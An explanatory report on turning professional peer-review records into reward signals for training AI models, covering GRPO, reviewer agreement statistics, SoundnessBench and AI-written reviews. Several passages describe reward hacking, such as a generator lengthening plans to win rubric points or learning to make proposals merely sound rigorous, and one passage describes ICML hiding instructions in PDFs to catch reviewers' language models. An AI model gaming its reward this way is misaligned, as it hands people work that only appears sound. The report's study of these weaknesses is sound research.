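# Professional critique as a reward signal where no mechanical checker exists

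## What it means to train a model on professional judgment

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For some work, a program can do the scoring, for example by running code against tests or checking a proof line by line. No program can do the same for a research proposal, an essay or a building design. Professionals judge these, and they have left large records of their judgments in journal reviews, editors' decisions, grant scores and prize lists. Several research groups are now trying to turn such records into scores for training models. It is still an open question whether these records can work as well for proposals as tests do for code.

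### How a score changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to a set of probabilities. The same prompt therefore tends to give a different answer on each try, and training uses that variation. The model being trained, the *generator* (usually called the "policy" in research papers), writes several answers to one prompt. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the *reward*. The training algorithm then slightly changes the model's internal settings so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats over thousands of prompts.

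Training moves the generator toward whatever raises the reward, without giving it a definition of good work. If the reward only roughly matches good work, the model learns the mismatch too.

Suppose a prompt asks for a study that would show whether a language model deceives its users. This has no right answer. One draft might plant a secret in a model and look for traces of it in the model's internal activity. Another might compare the model's answers when it appears to be under observation with its answers when it does not. Either draft could be careful or hopeless, and an experienced researcher could often tell which before anyone ran the study. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) build on this kind of judgment in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They write that carrying out a plan would be the ideal test of it but is slow and expensive, whereas researchers can often find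 a plan's faults at the start of a project, as a supervisor does with an apprentice.

### Where the score can come from

A *mechanical checker* decides by fixed rules whether an output is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual domains as mathematics and formal logic, where software can verify the steps; code, which can be run against unit tests; factual questions with an answer in a database; and games, which have a winner. Training a model this way is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Its advantage is that the score doesn't come from a learned model, whose mistakes the generator could exploit. The guide notes one exception, which is that outputs can pass the check without being correct, as when faulty code passes weak tests.

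That exception covers more cases than it seems to. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, warns that a score can be deterministic and still measure the wrong thing. It rates the gap between check and goal as low for exact answers in mathematics, but medium for search questions, where the score is often the word overlap between an answer and a reference, which can reward imprecise answers. For the deception study, a program could confirm that a proposal has a budget, runs to two pages and cites papers that exist. A generator trained on those checks would learn to write short proposals with budgets and real citations, but the proposals could still be useless.

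The second source is people hired to give opinions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used such people to train its InstructGPT models. The company hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them rank alternative outputs from a model. A second model, the *judge* (most papers say "reward model"), learned to predict which output the contractors would prefer, and its predictions became the reward for the generator. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

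*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the area, describes checker rewards as less noisy than human preferences but often rare, since most attempts at a hard problem fail. It also describes them as covering a narrow notion of quality, and regards human preferences as still necessary for subjective tasks. Hired raters are a poor fit for the deception study, though. A contractor who passes a screening test can judge which of two summaries reads better, but judging which of two experiments would detect a lying model takes someone who works on the problem, and those people are few and busy.

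Researchers have therefore taken an interest in judgments that professionals had already made for their own reasons. A conference committee that rejected a paper on deception, for example, did so to settle its programme. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, train judge models on which journals published existing work. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, train theirs on citations, which they describe as feedback that arises naturally in a research community and spares them the cost of human annotation. These judgments are plentiful and come from people who know the subject.

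The drawback has the same origin. An editor decides whether a particular journal should print a paper, and that decision depends partly on the journal's scope, the space available and what it printed last month. The editor also judges a finished paper, with results. The generator will write proposals, so the reward has to measure something the editor was not asked to judge.

### GRPO, or grading on a curve

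The algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the model matters here, because it determines which of a judge's errors do harm. Much recent work uses *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in training a model to solve mathematics problems. Earlier methods ran a separate network to estimate how good an answer to expect for each prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with its siblings. The generator writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, the scoring procedure gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

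$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to *COPO* (2025), answers above the group average become more likely and answers below it less likely. To keep these changes small, the algorithm limits how much it can gain from shifting any one token's probability in a single update, and it penalises the generator for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

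Suppose the generator writes eight proposals for the deception study and a judge scores them 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 out of ten. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. The best proposal gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −1.5, and the two that scored 5 get zero, so they don't affect the model's update.

Leniency in the reviewers behind a judge is harmless if it raises every draft's score by the same amount, because the mean rises equally and the drafts' scores relative to it don't change. But if the reviewers favor some feature of the text, such as length, only drafts with that feature get extra points, and the generator learns the same bias.

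The division also means that differences that may be pure noise can change the generator as much as real ones. If the judge can barely separate the eight drafts and scores them 5.02, 5.04, 5.04, 5.04, 5.05, 5.05, 5.07 and 5.09, the advantages come out exactly as before. The advantage falls to zero, leaving no signal, only when every answer in a group gets the same reward. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation for tasks that are too easy or too hard. It often affects mechanical checkers, when all the attempts fail, but seldom affects a judge that gives fractional scores, because such a judge nearly always produces a ranking, whether or not it has grounds for one.

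*DeepSeekMath* also reports that after training, the model's most frequent answer over many tries was right more often, but the chance that at least one of the tries was right did not improve. The gain seemed to come from making good answers more common rather than from any new ability. This result comes from one small model in 2024, on mathematics. If the same holds for proposals, a judge would mostly help a generator pick among ideas it could already have had.

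### Verdicts and critiques

Professional records contain *verdicts*, which are decisions, scores or ranks ("reject", "4 out of 10", "second prize"), and *critiques*, which are the written reasons or edits that come with them. For one of the deception proposals, the verdict might be a 4 and the critique might be "The control condition cannot separate a model that lies from a model that is merely wrong." The 4 is enough to rank the proposal against the others, but its author can learn what to repair from the critique.

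GRPO as described above needs only a draft's numerical score, and it gives every token in the draft the same advantage. If a broken control condition gives a proposal a below-average score, training makes the whole proposal less likely, including an excellent survey of earlier work. This partly evens out over enough drafts, but that takes more time and data. *DeepSeekMath* also tested rewarding each step of a solution separately, which worked better than a single reward at the end. A critique that identifies the broken control condition provides similarly local information, although a paragraph of research design is much harder to score than a step in a calculation.

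*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also criticizes judges that return only yes or no, because a response that satisfies some requirements and fails others still gets a single label. It proposes breaking the task into a checklist and giving partial credit. Critiques are a natural source of checklist items, but records of professional judgment vary widely in how much reasoning they contain. A list of prizewinners has verdicts and no reasons, while an editor's marked-up manuscript may be nearly all reasons.

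### Cheap writing, scarce judging

Gong and colleagues observe that AI has advanced fastest in the parts of science where something can check the output, and they see the bottleneck moving from producing ideas to deciding which ones deserve attention. Reviewing is already under strain. Submissions to arXiv, the main server where researchers post papers before formal review, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced new limits on how much each person may submit. They reached another record of 42,152 the next month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The machine-learning journal TMLR introduced yearly quotas per author in June. Some of the new papers are surely good, but they take just as long to review.

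Conferences have coped with rising submissions by recruiting more reviewers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000, so at least two in three members had not served the previous year. Other venues have run out of reviewers. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter in which a journal declined to consider Turner's paper because its reviewing capacity had not kept pace with submissions.

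The shortage also affects the records. ICML, a machine-learning conference that handled over 24,000 papers in 2026, assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned all use of language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) found in a survey afterwards that 22.5% of respondents under the ban had used one anyway. The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, but anyone who trains a judge on reviews from 2026 is training it partly on the output of other models.

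Much of AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, consists of forecasting what future systems might do or working out what a model believes and intends. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) argue in *TASTE* that progress on many such questions cannot be scored with verifiable rewards. They also think it might become necessary to automate this research if automated AI development advances faster than the work of making it safe. Models that cannot tell a good safety proposal from a bad one would be a weak basis for that automation. On the paper's test, the best model matched researchers' preferences in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

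### Three conditions

Past verdicts can serve as a reward only if three conditions are met, and any one can fail while the others hold.

A model can learn from reviewers' verdicts only if the reviewers agree to some extent. If two specialists would give the same deception proposal unrelated scores, its label is close to random. Less agreement may be needed than it seems, because a judge model learns from thousands of verdicts and independent errors tend to cancel out. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies that found a kappa of 0.17 between individual reviewers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They still maintain that whole fields sort work into tiers consistently. The amount of noise that is tolerable depends on how many verdicts there are and how they are combined.

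The reviewers' agreement must also reflect quality. A panel might agree about the deception proposals because its members recognise a sound experiment, or because they all favour a fashionable method or prose that sounds like their own. Adding reviewers will not correct a shared bias, because averaging removes only the errors on which people differ. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own labels. They treat a journal's tier as a proxy for how a field evaluates work and do not claim that it is the true quality of the idea.

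Finally, the signal must stay reliable when a generator is trained to maximise it. The judge learned from works that were not written to please it. Training then favours whatever raises the judge's score, which can lead to drafts that the judge can't assess reliably. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks learned judges below executable tests for this reason, and cites work reporting a "reliability cliff" at the point where rewards stop being mechanically checkable. Goel and colleagues saw a mild case when they trained a generator on scores from a list of criteria. Its research plans grew much longer, which they attributed to long plans covering more criteria and to a known bias of model judges toward length. They set a strict limit on the length of the final plan, but no similarly simple measure can detect when a generator has learned to make proposals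 sound rigorous.

One defence is to keep retraining the judge on the generator's current output. *DeepSeekMath* did this, mixing in 10% of older data, and it was easy because fixed rules supplied the labels for the new answers. A record of past reviews contains no verdicts on new proposals, so experts would have to judge those as well.

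## Choosing the record of judgments

Conferences, journals and funders keep records for their own purposes and have little reason to store some things a judge would need, such as rejected submissions or the exact version a reviewer read. The choice of record therefore limits what a judge can learn.

### What the records hold

| Record | What it stores | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conference reviews | The paper, several reviews with scores, the authors' replies, the decision | Reviewers' names, private discussion, scores from before the replies and, at most venues, rejected papers |
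| Multi-round journal reviews | Each round of reports and replies | Rejected manuscripts, usually the editor's letter |
| Journal placement | Which journal printed a paper | Earlier rejections, all reasons |
| Grant scores | A panel's marks and comments on a plan | For outsiders, nearly everything except the awards |
| Editors' changes to drafts | The text before and after | Usually the reason for each change, and the drafts the editor declined |
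| Prizes and jury rankings | The winner, often a shortlist | The other entries, the votes, the jury's discussion |

Most work so far uses OpenReview, a website where the large machine-learning conferences run their reviewing. A paper there typically gets three or four reviews, the authors reply, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) note in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* that ICLR keeps a public page for every paper, accepted or not, while NeurIPS and ICML show mostly accepted papers because few authors choose to leave a rejected one on display. This difference matters a great deal for training. At ICML 2026 it hides most of what the reviewers judged, because 18,109 of 24,661 submissions (73%) were rejected or withdrawn, by Dudík's count.

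A judge trained only on accepted papers would learn to tell good work from very good work, but many of a generator's drafts won't be good. Adding the few rejected papers whose authors left them public doesn't help much, because people willing to display a rejection are probably not typical.

Journals offer longer exchanges. *Nature Communications* has routinely published its reviews since November 2022, and *FirstPass* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,668 of these multi-round dialogues across five sciences. All of them concern papers that the journal went on to publish, and 97.7% lack the text of the editor's decision letter, so *FirstPass* uses the number of review rounds as the label. Singh and colleagues complain that the major review datasets come only from computer science. This is nearly right, but *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists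 one multidisciplinary collection, MOPRD.

Journal placement, which Gong and colleagues used, covers far more papers than any set of reviews, but it doesn't show where else a paper was submitted. A paper in a middling journal may have been rejected by better ones, or its authors may never have tried them.

For the deception study, grant scores would be the best match, because a panel judges a plan before anyone has carried it out. They are also the hardest to get, because funders generally publish the awards they made but keep declined applications, scores and discussions confidential. Researchers who want judgments of plans therefore mostly take reviews of finished papers and try to infer how the original plans would have been judged.

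Unlike the other records, jury rankings from architectural design competitions compare entries that all answer the same brief. This suits GRPO, which compares drafts written for the same prompt. Conference reviewers, by contrast, score papers on unrelated subjects. But competition organisers often publish only the winners and a shortlist, and a second prize is hard to learn from without the designs that ranked below it.

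Reviewers are also anonymous in nearly all these records. Anonymity makes frank criticism easier, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether a 4 came from a reviewer who gives everything a 4.

### Which decision to use

The final decision is probably the poorest label available, though it is the obvious one. It depends on space and on a discussion that outsiders can't read, and occasionally it has nothing to do with the paper. ICML 2026 sent PDFs to reviewers it had barred from using language models, with hidden instructions for any model given the file to include two rare phrases in its answer. The organisers caught 398 reviewers who were also authors and rejected 497 of their submissions as a penalty, which a table of decisions would show in the same way as rejections for poor quality.

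Scores avoid that problem. An overall rating still mixes originality, importance, writing and correctness, but ICLR reviewers also give separate scores, including one for soundness. For the deception proposals, the soundness score comes closest to measuring whether the experiment could detect a lying model.

When a reviewer changes a rating after the authors reply, OpenReview overwrites the old one, so the record keeps only the final rating. Sharma and colleagues cite work that found 75% to 81% of reviews unchanged, so perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the final ratings reflect the authors' reply as well as the paper.

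### What the reviewer saw

Papers change after review too. Idahl and Ahmadi (2025), in *OpenReviewer*, fine-tuned a model to write reviews and noticed that the faults reviewers found are often fixed in a paper's latest version. A model trained on that version and the original reviews would learn to report faults that aren't there. They downloaded the earliest available version, but some venues no longer hold the anonymous originals, so some papers in their data show authors' names that the reviewers never saw. Pairing the earliest text with the final rating also creates a mismatch wherever a rebuttal changed a reviewer's mind.

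Judging proposals raises a larger difficulty, because the reviewers of a paper knew how its experiments came out. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to turn finished papers back into plans for *SoundnessBench*, which tests whether models can judge a research plan before anyone carries it out. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to copy out each paper's hypothesis and experiments in nearly the original words, and to omit results and any hint of acceptance. The instructions allowed "we propose" but forbade phrases such as "we show" and "outperforms".

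A second procedure checked the extracts. One model split each extract into single claims, a search found the relevant passages in the paper, and another model judged whether those passages supported each claim. Ho and colleagues kept an extract if the paper supported at least 70% of its claims.

That check catches invented content but not leaked results, because the paper would support a leaked result too, and the instructions for splitting the text tell the model to skip claims about outcomes anyway. The check would also miss a control experiment dropped during extraction, and that omission could make a sound plan look careless.

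Some hindsight probably remains after any masking. Researchers choose which experiments to report once they know the results, so a plan recovered from a paper is likely to be tidier than one written beforehand. For example, one extract in the benchmark specifies four sample sizes from 500 to 5,000 and 100 repetitions, which a real proposal might well leave open.

### Keeping the test later than the training

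OpenReview is public, so a language model may have been trained on a paper's reviews before it is tested on that paper. The usual remedy is to test on the newest material. Idahl and Ahmadi held out 400 papers from the two most recent conferences in their data. The reviews need to be newer than all of the model's training data, including its pretraining data, and developers don't always disclose how recent that data is. Ho and colleagues ran a separate check on ICLR 2026 papers, using only models with a documented cutoff before September 2025. Those models wrongly approved 77.5% of the weak proposals, against 73.9% in the full set, so memory of old verdicts does not seem to have inflated the models' scores.

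Authors often resubmit a rejected paper to the next conference with modest changes, so splitting by date can still put one version in the training data and its successor in the test set. Whoever builds the dataset has to search for such pairs separately.

### Licence and consent

*Nature Communications* publishes its reviews under the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and adapt the text if they give credit. Singh and colleagues give this as one reason for choosing the journal. But the licence covers copyright, not consent. A scientist who agreed to review a paper in 2023 may not have expected a model to be trained to imitate her. ICLR's reviewers at least knew that their reviews would be public.

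Unpublished material is harder to use because rejected manuscripts and declined grant applications contain ideas their authors may still want to publish first. Even the reviewers whom ICML allowed to use language models could give submissions only to services that don't train on user data. Someone who wanted ICML's missing 73% would presumably need agreement from the conference, the authors and the reviewers, and the people who agreed would again be a self-selected group. Mandatory publication avoids this self-selection because reviewers can opt out only by declining to review.

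### SoundnessBench: from 35,209 submissions to 1,099 proposals

Ho and colleagues began with 35,209 submissions to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. They dropped papers that organisers had rejected without review, since those rejections may have nothing to do with soundness. They then kept papers whose reviewers reported an average confidence of at least 3 out of 5 and roughly agreed on soundness, with a standard deviation below 15% of the scale. They labelled papers with a mean soundness score of 3 or more "high" and those with 2 or less "low", and dropped the rest. After extraction and checking, 1,099 proposals remained (641 high and 458 low), about 3% of the starting pool.

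The filters make the labels cleaner, but they also remove the middle of the range, so the benchmark contains no papers that score between 2 and 3. A programme committee probably argues hardest over those papers, and a competent generator may well produce drafts of about that quality.

Ho and colleagues then asked twelve models to label each proposal "high" or "low", without training them on the task. They tried an ordinary prompt and a strict one, which told the model to answer "low" unless the plan was clearly rigorous.

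| Model | Ordinary prompt: weak plans approved | Ordinary prompt: sound plans rejected | Strict prompt: weak plans approved | Strict prompt: sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 models | 74.0% | 8.2% | 19.9% | 63.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 98.0% | 0.6% | 60.7% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 2.8% | 27.8% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 25.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.4 had the best balance under the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal under the strict one. Newer versions have replaced the strongest of these models, so the exact rates are dated.

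A high approval rate wouldn't by itself ruin a reward, because GRPO ignores leniency that applies equally to every draft. The model does need to rank sound proposals above weak ones. Treating the two prompts as two cutoffs on one scale gives a rough estimate of how often it would. Even on these clear cases, Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the twelve, would rank a random sound proposal above a random weak one about 73% of the time. Kimi-Linear, the worst, would do so about half the time, which is chance.

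The models' ratings do depend on the content of the plans. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and swapped in datasets and metrics from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It does worse with subtler faults, and sometimes approves a plan even after identifying the fault. One proposal promised a speech system that would be cheaper to run, but listed only measures of speech quality. GPT-5.4 identified the missing cost measure as an important omission and still rated the plan high. Ho and colleagues suspect that familiar datasets and a good list of comparisons outweigh a gap in testing the central claim.

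The reviewers behind all these labels had read complete papers. Ho and colleagues tested how much that mattered by recruiting 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models' error rate hardly changed. They approved 65.3% of the plans that the conference labels marked as weak and 64.8% of those that the researchers marked as weak.

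The labels changed more. The recall figures in the paper imply that the two sets agree on 260 of the 327 proposals, and where they disagree, the researchers were usually stricter. Of the 119 proposals that the conference reviewers had rated sound, the researchers rated 50 unsound. Of the 208 that the reviewers had rated unsound, the researchers rated only 17 sound.

So a low mark for a finished paper is a fairly good guide to the quality of its plan, but a high mark is a much weaker one. Good results may have swayed the conference reviewers, the extraction may have lost details that made a design convincing, or the researchers may have been stricter. One opinion per proposal isn't enough to separate these explanations. Whichever is right, someone building a judge for the deception proposals should trust this record's low soundness marks more than its high ones.

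### Machine-written reviews

More of the newest reviews appear to be AI-generated. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and AI-generated ones, then applied it unchanged to reviews from later years. In samples of nearly 2,000 ICLR reviews a year, it classed none as AI-generated in 2023, 7% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. For *Nature Communications*, the share rose from under 2% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. The AI-generated reviews used for training all came from one model, so the detector may miss text from others. Shen and Wang also think the figures understate how many reviewers had some help from AI.

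Pangram, a company that makes such detectors, examined the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 21% of them (15,899 reviews) as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some AI involvement. Dudík ran Pangram's detector on a sample of reviews from ICML 2026. It classed 52% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban, and 37% for papers whose reviewers could include people allowed to use a model to understand the paper or polish their text. Some of the remaining reviews still contain human judgment, since detectors often misclassify human reviews polished by a model as machine-written.

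Using a model to polish a review's wording does little harm to a record of verdicts, but letting it supply the opinion does damage the record. Sharma and colleagues found that reviews with signs of AI assistance were more lenient toward weak papers. When they had a model write entire reviews, its ratings were too close together to separate good papers from bad.

The ICML trial doesn't contradict this. The choice of policy left scores almost unchanged, but it also had a limited effect on reviewers' behaviour. Among randomly assigned reviewers, 48% of reviews were human-written under the ban and 35% without it, a gap of 13 percentage points. The trial's results put the policy's effect on a paper's score within about 0.07 points in either direction, on a scale from 1 to 6. If all of that effect came through the 13-point gap, machine involvement could still shift an individual review's score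 by up to about half a point.

Machine-written reviews also make agreement between reviewers weaker evidence. When three reviewers paste a paper into the same model, their matching reviews look like consensus but are closer to one independent opinion than three. A filter that keeps papers with similar scores, as SoundnessBench does, could even favour such papers. A judge trained on them would partly learn to reproduce a language model's assessments, which the benchmark's results suggest are often too favourable.

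King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. If that holds widely, machine reviews might make better labels than human ones. Asking a strong model for labels directly, with a known prompt, would then make more sense than collecting them from a conference, because an unmarked review from 2025 could come from any model, good or bad, with an unknown amount of human thought mixed in. AAAI kept AI and human reviews separate for 2026 by adding one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

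ICLR (2025) required reviewers for its 2026 meeting to disclose any use of a language model. Honest disclosure would let a researcher sort the reviews by whether a model was used, but many reviewers would probably not comply, given how many ICML reviewers admitted to breaking an outright ban.

Training only on reviews from before 2023 is the cautious choice, but it is hard to reconcile with testing on the newest papers, whose labels are the most likely to come from machines. Researchers can collect new human verdicts for a test set, as Ho and colleagues did for 327 proposals, but they could hardly do the same for a training set as large as Idahl and Ahmadi's, which had 79,000 reviews. Reviews from before 2023 will also contain very little about whether language models deceive their users.

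## How far expert reviewers agree

Published figures for agreement between reviewers range from almost none to nearly perfect, partly because studies use different statistics.

### Percent agreement, kappa and intraclass correlation

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (Baethge, Franklin and Mertens, 2013) compared every pair of reviewers who had read the same manuscript, across 206 manuscripts at a German medical journal. In 74.3% of pairs, both reviewers favoured publication (usually after revision) or both favoured rejection. This share is called *percent agreement* and is the simplest measure of how far reviewers agree.

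It looks respectable until one notices that these reviewers recommended rejection only 19% of the time. Two people who never opened the manuscripts, and recommended rejection at random at about that rate, would agree on roughly 70% of them. *Kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With $p_o = 0.743$ and $p_e = 0.696$, kappa is 0.16, so the reviewers' agreement was about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect.

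Baethge and colleagues think kappa is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. They prefer a variant by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which estimates chance agreement at only about 30% here and gives 0.63. They conclude that their reviewers agree well enough for an editor's purposes, which may be right if the editor wants to know whether a second opinion would usually match the first. Kappa is the better guide for training a judge, because a judge that approved every manuscript would match 81% of these reviews without telling any two manuscripts apart.

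When reviewers give scores, researchers usually report an *intraclass correlation*, or ICC:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{works}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{works}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The numerator is the variance from real differences in how reviewers as a group regard the works. The second term in the denominator covers everything else, such as one reviewer's harshness or another's dislike of a method. An ICC of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variation in scores comes from those differences between works, and that two reviewers' scores should have a correlation of roughly 0.2.

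One group of reviewers can differ by more points than another and still have a higher intraclass correlation (ICC). For *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews, all on a 1-to-7 scale, from four Norwegian research funders. At the Kavli Trust, a reviewer's score differed from the average for the same application by 1.00 point on average, compared with 0.54 at the Foundation Dam. Yet Kavli had the higher ICC, at 0.26 compared with 0.18 for Dam. Kavli's scores were spread almost twice as widely, so a one-point gap mattered less there. Dam's reviewers seemed to agree more closely largely because they gave nearly all applications similar scores.

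### The NeurIPS experiments

The cleanest test of agreement is to have two independent committees judge the same submissions. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014, did this with a random tenth of that year's submissions and reported the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

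| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepts | 101 | 580 |
| Split expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, one committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Many accounts of the 2014 experiment put the share at 57%, a figure from a blog post that the computer scientist Eric Price wrote just after the conference. He inferred from the target acceptance rate that each committee had accepted 37 or 38 papers, which would make kappa about 0.26. The full table, published later, shows that they accepted 43 and 44. Any estimate from so few accepted papers is imprecise, and Cortes and Lawrence put the share that a second committee would also accept at between 38% and 64%.

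The 2021 figure is firmer but slightly overstates agreement. It counts 118 papers as agreements only because their authors withdrew both copies after seeing the first reviews. Without them, kappa is about 0.31. Still, the process had become no noisier since 2014, even though submissions had grown more than fivefold.

Some splits were close calls. The senior reviewers marked which decisions could easily move up or down a category, and counting those close splits as agreement lowers the 2021 split rate from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously.

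The two committees agreed least about which papers to highlight with a talk. One picked 29 and the other 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Kappa for that choice is about 0.08. This is a reason to doubt that awards or highlighted papers would give the clearest examples for training a judge. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the committees also considered how broad an audience a paper would interest, which may be more subjective than its score.

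Cortes and Lawrence then asked how much of a score is one person's opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

The first part, $f_i$, is the opinion that all of a paper's reviewers share about it. The second is the reviewer's general leniency, and the third is the reviewer's own view of this paper. The fitted variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leniency aside, about half the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Cortes and Lawrence call $f_i$ "objective quality", though a prejudice common to all the reviewers would also be part of it.

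Individual opinion may account for more than half of the variance in a single reviewer's score. With the variances above, two single reviewers' scores would correlate at 0.50. But each committee's score was an average over at least three reviewers, which cancels some individual opinion and should raise the correlation between committees to about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which would fit if individual opinion made up about 70% of the variance in a single score, for an ICC near 0.3. The 2021 results also support a lower ICC, since the committees' average scores correlated at 0.58 before any discussion. One possible explanation for the gap is that reviewers on the same paper influenced one another in 2014, which would have inflated the model's estimate of shared opinion.

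### Journals and grant panels

Low agreement among reviewers is common beyond NeurIPS. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled the 48 studies behind the kappa of 0.17 that Gong and colleagues cite. Studies that reported correlations instead gave an average ICC of 0.34. Reliability did not differ detectably by discipline or by whether authors' names were hidden, but it was lower in larger studies. Expected reliability fell from 0.40 for studies of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for studies of 500, which Bornmann and colleagues attribute to journals printing small studies only when the agreement looks high. They advise readers to trust reports of high agreement less than reports of low agreement.

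Grant reviewers, the closest match for a judge of proposals, agree less. A single reviewer's ICC ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the four Norwegian funders. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a review of earlier work, cites figures of 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.23 for medical research. It also cites two studies that found much higher agreement, including one that reported 0.80 after accounting for some of the complexities of the process, so low agreement isn't inevitable.

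The lowest figures come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) analysed scores from 412 scientists on 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. For overall impact, the score that counts most in funding decisions, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2. A single reviewer's score would have a reliability under 0.1.

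Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, where the agreement among three of them in ranking proposals reached 0.35, and least about significance. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting earlier grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but may have little to do with the merit of the plan. This is awkward for the deception study because a generator's draft has no investigator, which leaves only the criteria on which reviewers agree less.

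The wording of the critiques matched even less well. Forscher and colleagues counted terms in nine categories, including praise such as "outstanding" and criticism such as "questionable", and found that the counts had essentially zero reliability across three reviewers of the same proposal. Individual reviewers, however, used similar language from one proposal to the next. Word counts are a crude measure, since two critiques can identify the same broken control in different terms, but these results suggest that a critique's tone depends more on its writer than on the proposal.

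Discussion among reviewers changes their scores without obviously improving them. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports on simulated NIH panels in which agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance. After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so different panels settled on different scores for the same application.

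OpenReview keeps only final ratings, so some of the matching scores there will result from discussion. This matters for anyone who filters a dataset by how closely reviewers' scores match. Independent reviews of the same work are better evidence of agreement, but they are rarer.

### The same order with different cut-offs

Gong and colleagues asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members in management research to each sort eight research pitches into four tiers. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.047.

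A second statistic, the ordinal form of Krippendorff's alpha, was much higher on the same ratings, at 0.307. It also has 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, but it penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to the editors sharing a rough sense of which pitches were better but drawing the boundaries between tiers in different places.

Suppose one editor puts three pitches in the first, second and third tiers, and a stricter colleague puts them in the second, third and fourth. Both editors rank the pitches in the same order, but a statistic that counts only exact matches shows no agreement because no pitch got the same label twice.

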